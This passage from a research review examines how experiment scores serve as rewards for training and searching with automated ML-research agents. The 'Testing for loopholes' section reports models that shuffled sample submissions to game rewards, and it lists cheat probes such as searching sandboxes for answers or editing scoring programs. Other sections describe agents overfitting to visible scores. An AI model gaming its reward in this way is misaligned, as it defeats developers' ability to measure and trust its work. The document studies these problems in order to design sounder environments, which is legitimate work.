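But there is good evidence that small models can predict results in larger ones, particularly for choosing training data. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, which took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips. In about 80% of pairs of datasets, the one that gave the better model at 150 million parameters, with roughly 2% of the compute, also gave the better model at one billion. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes predicted the better dataset no more accurately. Many of the mistakes were probably between datasets of nearly equal quality, where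 choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that data teams at the leading AI companies routinely rely on small models in this way. They also found that a slight change in the learning rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better, because each dataset has its own best learning rate. They therefore propose training the small models with a learning rate far below the normal one. The resulting models were poor, but the correlation between their ranking of 23 datasets and the ranking from carefully tuned billion-parameter models rose above 0.95. But a billion parameters is still small, and neither study shows what happens when a far larger model is trained on the same textbooks 200 times.

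Careful tuning also makes small experiments more informative about model design. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried random settings for models of different sizes. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Small models are therefore harder to tune, and if a researcher tries only a few settings, the results may mostly reflect luck. Sixteen settings at each size were too few to fit a reliable scaling law, but 256 were enough to predict the loss of larger models accurately. Trying that many settings is practical with small models because one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million.

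They then applied this approach to a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle: whether a Transformer should normalise its internal values (keep them within a steady range) before or after each processing step. Normalising before each step, now the standard practice, did better at the sizes they tested. But when they extrapolated, normalising afterwards would eventually do better if each design had its own lowest possible loss, and would not if they shared one. A program could have run all these experiments, but the researchers still had to use judgment to choose between the designs, considering all the evidence, including how hard each was to tune.

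### From loss to task performance

Developers hope that a lower loss will make a model better at answering questions or writing code. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend.

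The text used to measure the loss matters too. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by how well the models answered questions in a conversation at a given loss. RedPajama looked better when they measured the loss on C4, and C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code. An automatic score would therefore favour either dataset depending on which text was used, and that choice has no obvious right answer.

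Some of this irregularity may come from the simple formulas people use to predict performance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula.

Loss is a much better guide when the training data stays the same. In the 2026 paper on small experiments, Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their designs differ. If so, an optimiser that reaches every loss with 10% less compute also reaches every level of ability with 10% less, including on tasks whose scores nobody can predict. Loss would then be a sound reward for work on optimisers and model designs.

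A lower loss would not be a sound reward for work on data, as Lourie and colleagues point out, because changing the data breaks the link between loss and ability. They conclude that small experiments then have limited power to predict what a large model will do. This restriction is serious because Wang and colleagues consider better data the main driver of recent progress. Lambert's story about Tülu 3 fits their view, since the lucky find was a dataset.

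The alternative for data is to score the small models on the tasks themselves, and some benchmarks are much better for this than others. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, rate a benchmark by a ratio that is roughly:

signal-to-noise ratio = (best model's score − worst model's score) / standard deviation of one model's score near the end of training

Suppose that models trained on different datasets score between 30% and 40% on a benchmark. If one model's score typically varies by half a point late in training, the ratio of the 10-point range to that variation is 20, and the benchmark can separate most of the models. If the score varies by 2.5 points, the ratio is 4 and many comparisons will be unreliable. Across the benchmarks that Heineman and colleagues studied, the ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often experiments on small models identified the right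 dataset for a large one.

Developers can improve the ratio without training new models by averaging a model's scores over several points near the end of training, or by replacing right-or-wrong marks with the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A small model may fail every problem in a programming test, yet give the correct program a higher probability after training on one dataset than on another. When Magnusson and colleagues used this probability measure on two programming benchmarks, choosing a dataset based on the small models' results went from little better than guessing to being right about 80% of the time. The measure did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

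Forecasts of combined scores can be very accurate. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) used only smaller models to predict that a larger model would score 0.3837 on CORE, a collection of language tasks. The model scored 0.3865. The researchers predicted the model's loss on the answers to each task and converted that into accuracy, without using general validation loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple formula can predict benchmark accuracy directly from training compute.

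These results conflict less with the 39% figure than they seem to, because irregularities on single tasks partly cancel out in an average, and a researcher can choose tasks with fewer irregularities. A broad average is therefore a safer reward than any single task, but it may not show when a change has damaged a particular ability.

### From a benchmark to usefulness

There is less evidence on whether a higher benchmark score makes a model more useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that scaling laws predict technical measures, not value to users. Its example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI withdrew even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted. One withdrawal is weak evidence, since a company may drop a useful model because it costs too much to run.

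Naam found that METR's benchmark overstates what agents can reliably do inside companies. This finding comes closer to a measurement, but it covers whole models. It doesn't show whether a change that adds one point to a benchmark also helps people with their work, and a developer would need to know that to reward an agent for the change.

To test whether a change improves users' work, a developer could train two models that differ only in that change, randomly assign users to one or the other, and compare the work they produce. The models would have to be good enough for people to use, and the work might take weeks. A company could do this for a few promising changes, but not for every attempt in reinforcement learning.

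## Turning machine-learning tasks into training environments

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so developers who want to train automated researchers look for tasks where an experiment produces a number within minutes or hours. They package each task as an environment that includes a description, data, usually some starter code, a sandbox (an isolated computer where the agent's code runs), limits on time and computing power, and a program that scores the result.

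*MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is a public collection of 13 tasks, including classifying images, playing simple games and training a small language model. Each task comes with a baseline, a working but mediocre solution that the agent has to improve. *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) is a larger public collection, converted from more than 200 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset.

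### Choosing and packaging a task

Kaggle competitions are a popular source because each one already has a task description, datasets, a metric and a submission format (*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, 2026). Kaggle also publishes the human results. Many competitions are still unsuitable. The benchmark *MLE-bench* (2024) selected 75 from a list of 5,673. MLE-Dojo, which follows the format of MLE-bench, reviewed about 600 by hand to check that the descriptions were clear, the data available and the files of a manageable size.

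Software can now do most of the conversion. The pipeline in *Frontis-MA1* (2026) inspects a competition's files and writes a task description, a script that splits the data and a scoring program. It then scores the sample submission and tries again if there is an error. A language model rejects tasks that a trivial rule could solve or whose data leak the answers. This produced 2,240 tasks. Another 3,362 came from ordinary Kaggle datasets. The software also had to choose the objective for these tasks, and their quality was less consistent. People selected only 156 tasks by hand, from papers and existing benchmarks. *MLExpert* (2026) describes a similar team of agents that builds, checks and repairs environments.

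The resulting collection is large but not very varied, since 87% of the tasks in *Frontis-MA1* involve predicting a category or a number. *MLE-bench* presents Kaggle tasks as a sample of the daily work of engineers at leading AI companies, while Nathani and colleagues consider them narrow and mostly solved by existing methods. Identifying a plant from a picture of its leaf, for example, has little in common with choosing the data for a large language model.

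Published papers are closer to research but harder to turn into training environments, because a paper may lack clean data or a program that can score new attempts. *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling* (Cai and Behl, 2026) describes PaperBench as measuring how well agents replicate recent papers by dividing each replication into many parts and grading them against a rubric. Agents can earn partial credit this way, but someone has to write and apply the rubric. Research conference competitions are a compromise, but MLRC-Bench, which uses them, has only seven tasks.

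The developer must also limit steps and time, and these limits affect which ideas can succeed. MLGym allows 50 steps and restricts training time so that agents can't win just by building bigger models. MLE-Dojo allows 15 steps and 12 hours. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) gave each program ten minutes on two processors, but doubled the time for four tasks because hardly any honest attempt could finish. Short time limits reduce the computation each attempt uses but favour methods that learn quickly.

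### Deciding what the agent can see

An environment should have training data, validation data for comparing attempts, and a hidden test set for the reward. Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends, so Qiang and colleagues split the original training data to make a new test set and put its answers in a private folder. Human competitors were therefore scored on different test data from the AI agents, though *MLE-bench* expects comparisons across such splits to be fair on average.

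*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) also makes new splits, partly to stop models from overfitting to a fixed benchmark. But winning teams often publish their methods, so a model's training data may still include them. A careless split can also leak answers. If a medical dataset has five scans of each patient and the script divides the scans at random, a model can do well by recognising patients.

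Agents improve faster if they can see how well they are doing, but the score they see should not be the one that determines the reward. MLGym lets an agent request its test-set score as often as it likes, and MLE-Dojo scores every submission against the private answers without limiting submissions. Suppose an agent submits 20 equally good models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, to a test with 1,000 questions. Luck typically moves each score by about 1.3 percentage points, so if the errors were independent, the highest score would be about 2.4 points above the true accuracy. A reward based on that score would partly reflect how often the agent submitted.

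One alternative is to give the agent no official score. When *Frontis-MA1* tested its agent on MLE-bench, the search program removed the official score from the feedback, so the agent had to set aside some training data and use it to measure its own progress. This is harder, but human researchers have to do it too.

The agent can also see a validation score while the reward comes from a separate test set. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does something similar for web design, letting the agent run a changing selection of the checks, with relaxed standards, while the full set stays hidden. If the visible score rises faster than the hidden one, the agent is probably learning to satisfy the visible checks. Using separate visible and hidden scores seems best for most machine-learning tasks, since it requires only some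 extra data.

The developer must then decide which submission to reward. In four MLGym runs on image captioning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best attempt scored 0.298, slightly above the baseline's 0.279, but its best final submission scored 0.125. Rewarding the best attempt would encourage exploration, while rewarding the final submission would also teach the agent to keep track of its best result and return to it.

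### Turning the score into a reward

The scoring program might return an accuracy, a loss or a running time. The simplest reward is the raw score, with its sign reversed if lower is better. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* uses the raw score for 15 tasks with bounded metrics and the position on the human leaderboard for seven others. MLE-Dojo uses the leaderboard for every task. If a submission would rank in position p among N entries, its reward is:

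HumanRank = 1 − p/N

An agent that would come 150th out of 1,000 gets a reward of 0.85. MLE-Dojo averages the agent's ranks on Kaggle's public leaderboard, which is used during a competition, and its private one, which decides the final result. Scoring by rank puts all tasks on one scale, but the size of the reward depends on how closely the human scores are bunched. A tiny improvement may gain a hundred places where many scores are close together, and an agent already in first place gains nothing from a major breakthrough.

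Normalised gain avoids this by measuring how far the agent has come from a baseline towards a good reference score:

reward = (score − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

Developers usually limit the reward to between 0 and 1. During training, *Frontis-MA1* adjusts the range of scores that earn a reward. The best score so far earns 1, and the bottom of the range is slightly below the 16th-best score. As the model improves, a score that once earned a good reward may earn nothing.

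GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so raw score and normalised gain produce the same advantages if every attempt succeeds and none reaches a limit. The advantages can differ greatly when some attempts fail, because the developer must then decide how much lower to score a failure than a poor result.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A finished competition involves sorting customer messages into 20 equally common categories, and 50,000 messages have correct labels. The starter code is 70% accurate and a strong human solution is 90% accurate. A developer builds the environment as follows:

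1. The task description tells the agent to write a program that sorts messages as accurately as possible.
2. The agent gets the starter code, one GPU and one hour, including training time.
3. The developer uses 40,000 messages for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for the test, and keeps all messages from the same customer together. The agent can check its validation score at any time.
4. When the agent has finished, the environment runs its program on the test messages, which the agent has never seen, and measures the accuracy.
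5. The reward is (accuracy − 0.70) / 0.20, limited to between 0 and 1. A failed run gets −0.1.

The model being trained makes four attempts. The first three would beat 60%, 10% and 8% of the human competitors. The last three columns show the advantages under the developer's reward and under two alternatives that give a failed run 0.

| Attempt | Test accuracy | Reward | Advantage, normalised gain | Advantage, raw accuracy | Advantage, rank |
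|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts a small language model | 86% | 0.8 | +1.64 | +0.83 | +1.71 |
| Tunes the starter code's settings | 74% | 0.2 | −0.15 | +0.47 | −0.40 |
| Corrects spelling in the messages | 72% | 0.1 | −0.45 | +0.41 | −0.49 |
| Runs out of time | None | −0.1 | −1.04 | −1.71 | −0.82 |

If the reward is raw accuracy, the two minor improvements get about half as much credit as the much better program, because all three score well above a failed attempt. Rewarding normalised gain or rank makes only the best attempt more likely.

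If the developer changed the penalty for failure from −0.1 to −1, the advantages under normalised gain would become +1.19, +0.27, +0.12 and −1.58, and training would again favour any attempt that ran successfully. This may help early on, when a model needs to learn to produce working programs. Later it would discourage ambitious ideas, which fail more often. *Frontis-MA1* instead replaces the GRPO formula with one that gives extra weight to the best attempt in each group, since only the best program matters at the end of a search.

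### Partial credit

If all four attempts run out of time, they all get −0.1 and the agent learns nothing. The developer could add small rewards for intermediate steps, such as loading the data, training a model and saving a working program. An attempt that nearly finished would then score higher than one that crashed immediately, but the agent might also learn to collect the small rewards and neglect accuracy.

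A safer method is to measure progress with a number Φ and reward each step by the change in Φ. An agent that undoes its progress loses what it gained, so repeating an easy step earns nothing. Over T steps, the rewards add up to:

(Φ_1 − Φ_0) + (Φ_2 − Φ_1) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_(T−1)) = Φ_T − Φ_0

GRPO gives each attempt a single advantage, so only this total matters, and the step rewards amount to a bonus for the attempt's final state. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* makes this point and uses a single reward at the end, which it describes as the hardest kind to exploit.

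*Frontis-MA1* gets more detailed feedback by splitting the project into single operations. It trains the model to draft a program, improve one, fix one or combine two, and the sandbox runs and scores the result of each operation. A good revision therefore isn't penalized for later mistakes, but a revision that makes a later success possible may earn little. The sandbox also reports whether a program crashed, timed out or saved its results in the wrong format, which the agent can use even when it earns no reward.

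### Testing for loopholes

A developer can test an environment by trying to cheat, for example by submitting random guesses, searching the sandbox for the answers or trying to edit the scoring program. The developer should also run a known good solution, because a broken environment may give it a low score.

In the invented example, random guesses would be about 5% accurate and get a reward of 0, which is better than the −0.1 for a failed run. A model that usually fails could therefore learn to guess. Something like this happened in early experiments for *Frontis-MA1*, where models working on difficult tasks shuffled the sample submission and handed it in. Their rewards stayed very low. The developers had another language model check each program before it ran, and they gave suspected cheats a reward of −0.5.

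Giving every result below the baseline the same reward as a failure would also remove the incentive to guess. MLGym's overall ranking does this by treating agents that fail to beat the baseline like agents that produce nothing. But in training, a program that reached 69% accuracy without guessing would get the same reward as one that crashed, so the model couldn't learn that the program was close to the baseline.

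Testing environments before training doesn't catch every fault. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes to 114 collections of environment code during a single training run, after the developers had already audited the environments. In public software-engineering environments, they found the correct fix in the project's version history, reference solutions on another branch of the code, and the names of hidden tests in the feedback. Other tasks had blank descriptions. Machine-learning environments are built from the same kinds of parts, so they probably have similar faults.

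### What MLGym and MLE-Dojo can reward

MLGym can reward many kinds of work because each task has its own scoring program, which might test a trained model, a game strategy or the speed of a piece of code. One task, training a small language model to a lower loss, closely resembles real AI research. The best agent reduced the loss from 4.67 to 3.97.

But 13 tasks are very few to train on, and many of the baselines are weak. On one image-classification task the baseline was 49.7% accurate and the best agent reached 89.5%, so agents can earn large rewards using well-known methods. Nathani and colleagues found that the models they tested, which date from 2024, mostly improved on baselines by choosing better settings and didn't invent new algorithms. Agents might also earn much of their early reward for following instructions, since about 75% of the errors that ended runs came from problems such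 as missing or wrongly formatted submissions.

MLE-Dojo has enough tasks for training, including 150 reserved for that purpose. *AceGRPO* (2026) used 134 MLE-Dojo tasks for reinforcement learning after removing 68 that overlapped with MLE-bench, the benchmark it used to test the model. MLE-Dojo can reward almost anything that makes predictions more accurate, including cleaning the data, choosing a better model and fixing bugs. However, it scores only the predictions, so an agent would get no extra reward for finding a way to train equally accurate models with half the computing power or for discovering why its method worked.

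### Generating tasks automatically

Cai and Behl's pipeline creates tasks in MLGym's format without human help. It uses GPT-5 throughout:

1. **Topic sampling.** GPT-5 lists 1,000 different machine-learning topics.
2. **Dataset proposal.** GPT-5 writes a task for each topic and suggests a dataset. The pipeline looks for the closest match on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, and discards the task if it finds none. Tasks such as games may need no dataset.
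3. **Code generation.** GPT-5 writes the configuration files, a baseline solution and a scoring program.
4. **Self-debugging.** A GPT-5 agent attempts the task. If an error occurs, GPT-5 either gets the error message and repairs the code or starts the code again. The pipeline drops tasks that still fail after a fixed number of tries.

About 500 tasks survived. This process shows that the code runs, but a scoring program can run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing.

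Cai and Behl then had GPT-5 attempt each task up to 256 times and trained two small models, with four and eight billion parameters, to imitate about 34,000 of the attempts. The models' overall MLGym scores rose by 9% and 12%. The training didn't use reinforcement learning, and the task scores hardly affected which attempts the models copied. An attempt qualified if it included at least one successful submission and wasn't too long.

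The experiment therefore shows that generated tasks can produce useful demonstrations, but it doesn't test whether their scores make good rewards. Cai and Behl say the tasks could also support reinforcement learning, but that long training jobs and different scoring scales would make this difficult. They acknowledge that the small models may have improved partly by getting used to MLGym's format, which all the generated tasks shared. The models also learned only from GPT-5's successes, so they saw no examples of tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do.

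### The problem and the metric

In all these environments, the agent starts with a problem and a metric that it did not choose. Nathani and colleagues define six levels of research ability, from reproducing a paper to pursuing a research programme for years. They place MLGym at the second level, which is improving a baseline that is not the best known solution. In Cai and Behl's pipeline, GPT-5 chooses the problems, so the models in training never practise choosing them.

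A fixed metric also determines which discoveries earn a reward. An environment that scored only instruction-following would not have rewarded the gain in mathematics that Lambert found by accident with Tülu 3, so an agent trained in it would have had no incentive to look for one.

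## Results of searching and training against experiment scores

Once an environment can score an experiment, developers can use the score for search or for reinforcement learning. In search, a model proposes changes, the environment scores them, and a program keeps the best and shows them to the model when asking for more. Search leaves the model unchanged, while reinforcement learning trains it to make better proposals even when it can't see its earlier ones. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) compare a model used only for search to a student who keeps guessing at a hard assignment but never learns the ideas behind it.

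Search depends less on the score than reinforcement learning does. It needs only one good proposal among hundreds, and the bad ones only use the computing power needed to test them. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model on every attempt, so crashes and unremarkable successes influence it as much as rare good ideas do. A successful search shows that the model sometimes proposes something good and that the score can identify it, but not whether training on the scores would make good proposals more common.

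### Search with a fixed model

The best-known search system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May 2025. Language models propose changes to a program, and automatic tests run and score each version. An evolutionary algorithm then picks promising versions for the models to combine and change further.

Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also made one important kernel (a small program that runs directly on the chip) 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. This implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time. A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) added that the system had cut the surplus data that Spanner, Google's database, writes to storage, lowering the ratio of data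 written to data requested by 20%.

Google reported these figures itself, but they describe systems in daily use, which is better evidence than a benchmark score. They come from making existing software more efficient, which is some of the easiest research to check, so they are weak evidence about searching for better data or training methods.

Karpathy's autoresearch applies search to the training recipe itself. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, describe it as a 630-line script that needs a single GPU. It repeats three steps:

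1. A language model reads the training code and a summary of earlier attempts, then proposes a change.
2. The script trains a small model with the changed code for five minutes and measures its validation loss.
3. If the loss has improved, the script keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old code.

He and colleagues rebuilt this loop and ran it for 500 rounds on each of four tasks, including pre-training a model with 124 million parameters. The model proposing the changes kept editing different lines of code, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50 to 70%. It favoured changes to the optimiser and learning rate from the start, and the rule of keeping whatever worked strengthened this tendency.

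The gains were also smaller than they looked. On the pre-training task, the loop lowered its own validation loss by 0.142 but the loss on other text by only 0.058. Some difference is expected when the text changes, but across the four tasks the gap widened as the loop went on, which suggests that later changes increasingly suited the data used for scoring. He and colleagues reduced the decline in variety by 69% with a version of the loop that favours neglected kinds of change, rejects near-copies of recent ones, and returns to earlier code when a separate test shows too large a gap. This version improved its own score about as quickly as the original.

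### Search on two research problems

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tried both search and reinforcement learning on the same two problems. They first built an automated executor, which takes an idea written in ordinary language and returns its score. Its implementer prompts a language model for ten versions of the code change, has it revise any that don't fit the existing code, and submits the first that fits. A scheduler then finds free GPUs, and a worker runs the experiment and uploads the results.

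In one environment, the task is to find a better way to train a model on mathematics problems, starting from GRPO. In the other, the task is to improve nanoGPT, a small public program for training a language model.

| | GRPO environment | nanoGPT environment |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained in each experiment | 1.5 billion parameters | 124 million parameters |
| Hardware for each idea | 1 GPU | 8 GPUs for 25 minutes |
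| Reward | Highest validation accuracy during the run | 1 / validation loss |
| Reward for a failed run | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline result | 48.0% accuracy | 35.9 minutes to reach a loss of 3.28 |
| Best result from search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

In the first round of search, the model proposes a batch of new ideas. In the second round, half the proposals are variations on ideas that beat the baseline and half are meant to be completely new. The share of variations grows in later rounds. Over the whole search, each model produced 500 ideas for the GRPO environment and 800 for nanoGPT.

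Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the best GRPO result. By the second round it had found that removing the algorithm's cap on updates and a related correction worked better in this set-up, and it then tuned the settings. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the best nanoGPT result by combining several changes to the model's design with new settings and an average of the model's parameters over training. Opus kept finding better ideas, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

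Showing the models their earlier results helped. On nanoGPT, three rounds of search with GPT-5 clearly beat the best of 240 ideas that GPT-5 proposed independently.

The comparison with people is mixed. The human accuracy of 68.8% comes from the best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem as an assignment. Search beat it by only 0.6 points with the highest of 500 scores, so the lead could be luck. On nanoGPT, the best entry on a public leaderboard was more than nine times as fast as the best program from search. Si and colleagues didn't test whether any of the ideas work on larger models or other data.

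### Training a small model on Kaggle tasks

The most encouraging results for training come from Yang, He-Yueya and Liang's *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026). They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with only three billion parameters, on each of 12 Kaggle tasks from MLE-bench. They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and training took one to three days per task on eight GPUs.

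They first had to deal with experiments that take different amounts of time. To avoid leaving GPUs idle, developers usually run reinforcement learning asynchronously: many workers test programs at once, and the training program updates the model as results come in. Fast programs return more results in a given period, so they have more influence. If π is the probability that the model chooses a program, Δt its running time, A its average advantage and T the length of the period, Yang and colleagues estimate that:

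influence of the program ≈ π × (T / Δt) × A

Suppose one worker spends an hour on programs that take a minute and have an advantage of 0.5, while another spends it on programs that take 30 minutes and have an advantage of 2. The first worker returns 60 results with a total influence of 30. The second returns two results with a total influence of 4, so training favours the worse programs.

Yang and colleagues correct this by multiplying each update by the program's running time. They call these duration-aware updates. Δt cancels out, so the totals in the example become 30 and 120, the same ratio as the advantages.

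The formula assumes that each kind of program gets a fixed share of the workers. If workers instead chose a new program whenever they finished one, fast and slow programs would return results equally often in the long run. Slow programs would still be at a disadvantage, because some hit the time limit and others finish only after the model has shifted towards fast ones. But the bias might be smaller than the formula implies, and the correction too strong.

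The bias appeared on one text-classification task, where ordinary training settled on a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower method scored 0.65. With duration-aware updates, the model found slower but better methods, and its best scores across tasks rose by an average of 3.85%.

Partial credit made a bigger difference, raising the best scores by 22% over plain PPO. Without it, some training runs never produced a valid submission. Yang and colleagues gave a program that failed completely a reward of −10. A separate, unchanging copy of Qwen added print statements to each program, such as "loaded data" after the code that loads the data. The reward rose by 0.1 for each of seven possible messages that appeared when the program ran. A program that completed every step but saved its answers in the wrong place would get −9.3, while a valid submission got its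 actual score, usually between −1 and 1. Because of this gap, a program could never get as much reward from printing messages as from submitting a valid answer.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues used agents that prompted larger models through AIDE, a program that organises repeated attempts at a task. These four tasks show how much the results varied:

| Task | Qwen, prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | GPT-4o, prompted for 100 hours | Qwen, trained |
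|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying leaves (lower is better) | 0.884 | 0.436 | 0.846 | 0.124 |
| Finding the phrase that conveys a tweet's mood | 0.027 | 0.448 | 0.283 | 0.596 |
| Grading essays | 0.331 | 0.794 | 0.759 | 0.746 |
| Matching phrases from patents | 0.065 | 0.805 | 0.588 | 0.527 |

Yang and colleagues report that the trained model beat Claude on eight of the 12 tasks and was 22% better on average. It had the best score on seven tasks of any model in their main comparison.

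The comparison favours the trained model in some ways. Its reward came from the same grader that produced the final results, and its reported score is the best of 128 final programs. The researchers also chose tasks on which Qwen could already produce a validly formatted submission, and the larger models date from 2024. The improvement over Qwen's starting point is more convincing, because it is large on nearly every task. But the researchers trained each copy on one task and tested it on the same task, so the experiment doesn't show that training made Qwen better at machine-learning engineering in general.

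### The average improves but the best result doesn't

Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on the more open-ended task of proposing ideas in the GRPO and nanoGPT environments, with the executor's score as the reward. The training itself used standard GRPO, with very large groups of 256 ideas in the GRPO environment and 128 in the nanoGPT environment. Running a whole group at once took 256 GPUs in the first environment and 1,024 in the second.

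The average reward rose in both environments. In the GRPO environment, average accuracy went from 25.3% to 34.3% after 40 rounds. In the nanoGPT environment, the average of 1/loss went from 0.194 to 0.246 after 68 rounds. But the highest reward in each round fluctuated with no clear upward trend.

Even the rise in the average may have little to do with better ideas. Failed runs count as zero, so the average can rise just because more ideas run successfully. If every working nanoGPT idea scored about 0.30, an increase from 65% to 82% in the share of ideas that ran successfully would account for the whole gain. Both final averages are also below the unmodified baselines' scores of 48.0% and about 0.307.

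The ideas became simpler. At the start, 51 of the 128 nanoGPT ideas in a round made one of two easy changes, either replacing one normalisation method with another or averaging nanoGPT's parameters over the course of its training. By the end, 119 did. The model proposing the ideas also came to write much shorter reasoning before each one. Ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run, so Si and colleagues suspect that the model learned to avoid complicated ideas.

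The invented example below shows how the reward can cause this. Its ambitious idea matches the best loss from the nanoGPT search but is hard to implement.

| | Safe idea | Ambitious idea |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when it runs | 3.25 | 3.14 |
| Reward when it runs | 0.308 | 0.318 |
| Chance that it runs | 95% | 40% |
| Average reward | 0.292 | 0.127 |
| Best reward in ten tries | 0.308 | 0.318 (99% likely) |

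Search would find and keep the ambitious idea, but reinforcement learning would make it rarer until it ran about 92% of the time. Whether an idea runs depends heavily on the model that writes the code. In the GRPO environment, 84% of Sonnet's ideas ran when Sonnet implemented them, but 42% did when GPT-5 implemented them. A reward of zero may therefore penalise a good idea for a bug introduced by the model that implemented it.

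A different reward scale might help. If the reward were normalised gain, with the baseline's loss of 3.255 scored as 0 and a loss of 3.14 as 1, the safe idea would average 0.04 and the ambitious one 0.40. Si and colleagues don't report trying this. But the scale probably doesn't fully explain why the highest reward didn't rise. In the GRPO environment, the best ideas scored over 20 percentage points above the baseline, so rewards differed much more between good and mediocre ideas, and the highest reward still didn't rise.

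Si and colleagues care more about the highest reward than the average because one breakthrough is worth more to research than many safe ideas. A research team can adopt its best result and discard the rest, whereas a chatbot user usually sees a single answer and depends on average quality. The average still matters to researchers, since a model whose ideas usually work wastes fewer experiments. But a higher average can come with a lower maximum. If the scores of 128 ideas follow a bell curve, the best is typically about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. If training raises the average by one standard deviation and halves the spread, the best idea is typically only about 2.3 of the original standard deviations above the old average.

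Three attempts to fix the problem produced no clear improvement. Showing the model ideas from the previous round made little difference. Rewarding longer reasoning stopped it from shrinking, but the total reward no longer rose. Penalizing ideas that resembled earlier ones kept the proposals varied but didn't make them much better. Si and colleagues stopped these runs early, so longer training might have given different results.

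The experiment also doesn't settle whether search is better than reinforcement learning. The search used Claude and GPT-5, which are stronger than Qwen3-30B, and it built on earlier results, while the main training runs started each time from the same baseline code. Yang and colleagues did improve their best results by training. Their model may have had more to gain, because it failed at basic steps at first and because well-known methods are enough to do well on many Kaggle tasks.

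### Training for the best result

Changing what the training rewards has reduced the problem but hasn't removed it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues went furthest, with a method called TTT-Discover that trains a model on a single problem and keeps only the best solution. It replaces the average reward with this objective, where R is an attempt's reward and β controls how strongly training favours the best attempts:

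objective = log(average of e^(βR))

Ignoring a term that keeps the model close to its original version, the advantage of an attempt is then:

advantage = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR)) − 1

With β set to 10, four attempts are enough to show the difference from GRPO.

| Reward | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under the new objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.34 | −0.99 |
| 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.94 |
| 0.6 | +0.45 | −0.53 |
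| 0.8 | +1.34 | +2.46 |

TTT-Discover's training objective reinforces only the best attempt, whereas GRPO also makes the second-best more likely. A fixed value of the objective's parameter β didn't work well across problems, so TTT-Discover adjusts β during training.

The method also includes search. Most attempts start from an earlier solution, and the program favours solutions that have led to the best results, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested each part on a contest to write the fastest kernel for an operation used in predicting protein structures, and gave every version of the method the same number of attempts.

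| What training rewards | Builds on earlier solutions | Fastest kernel (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | No | 5,352 |
| Average result | No | 5,329 |
| Best result | No | 5,274 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Average result | Yes | 1,986 |
| Best result | Yes | 1,203 |

The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds. Most of the improvement came from building on earlier solutions, and training without doing so achieved almost nothing. Once the model could build on earlier solutions, training for the average made the best kernel only 4% faster than search alone, while training for the best result cut its time by 42%. The table seems to report one run per version, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions. Still, the differences suggest that Si and colleagues' training failed partly because it rewarded the average and started over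 each time.

TTT-Discover also set records on two mathematics problems and would have won two past programming contests. It fell short of the record on another mathematics problem and didn't clearly beat the best human in a second kernel contest. None of its tasks involved training a language model, and it would be hard to apply to such experiments because it made 25,600 attempts at each problem. If each attempt were a nanoGPT experiment using eight GPUs for 25 minutes, as in Si and colleagues' work, the total would be about 85,000 GPU-hours.

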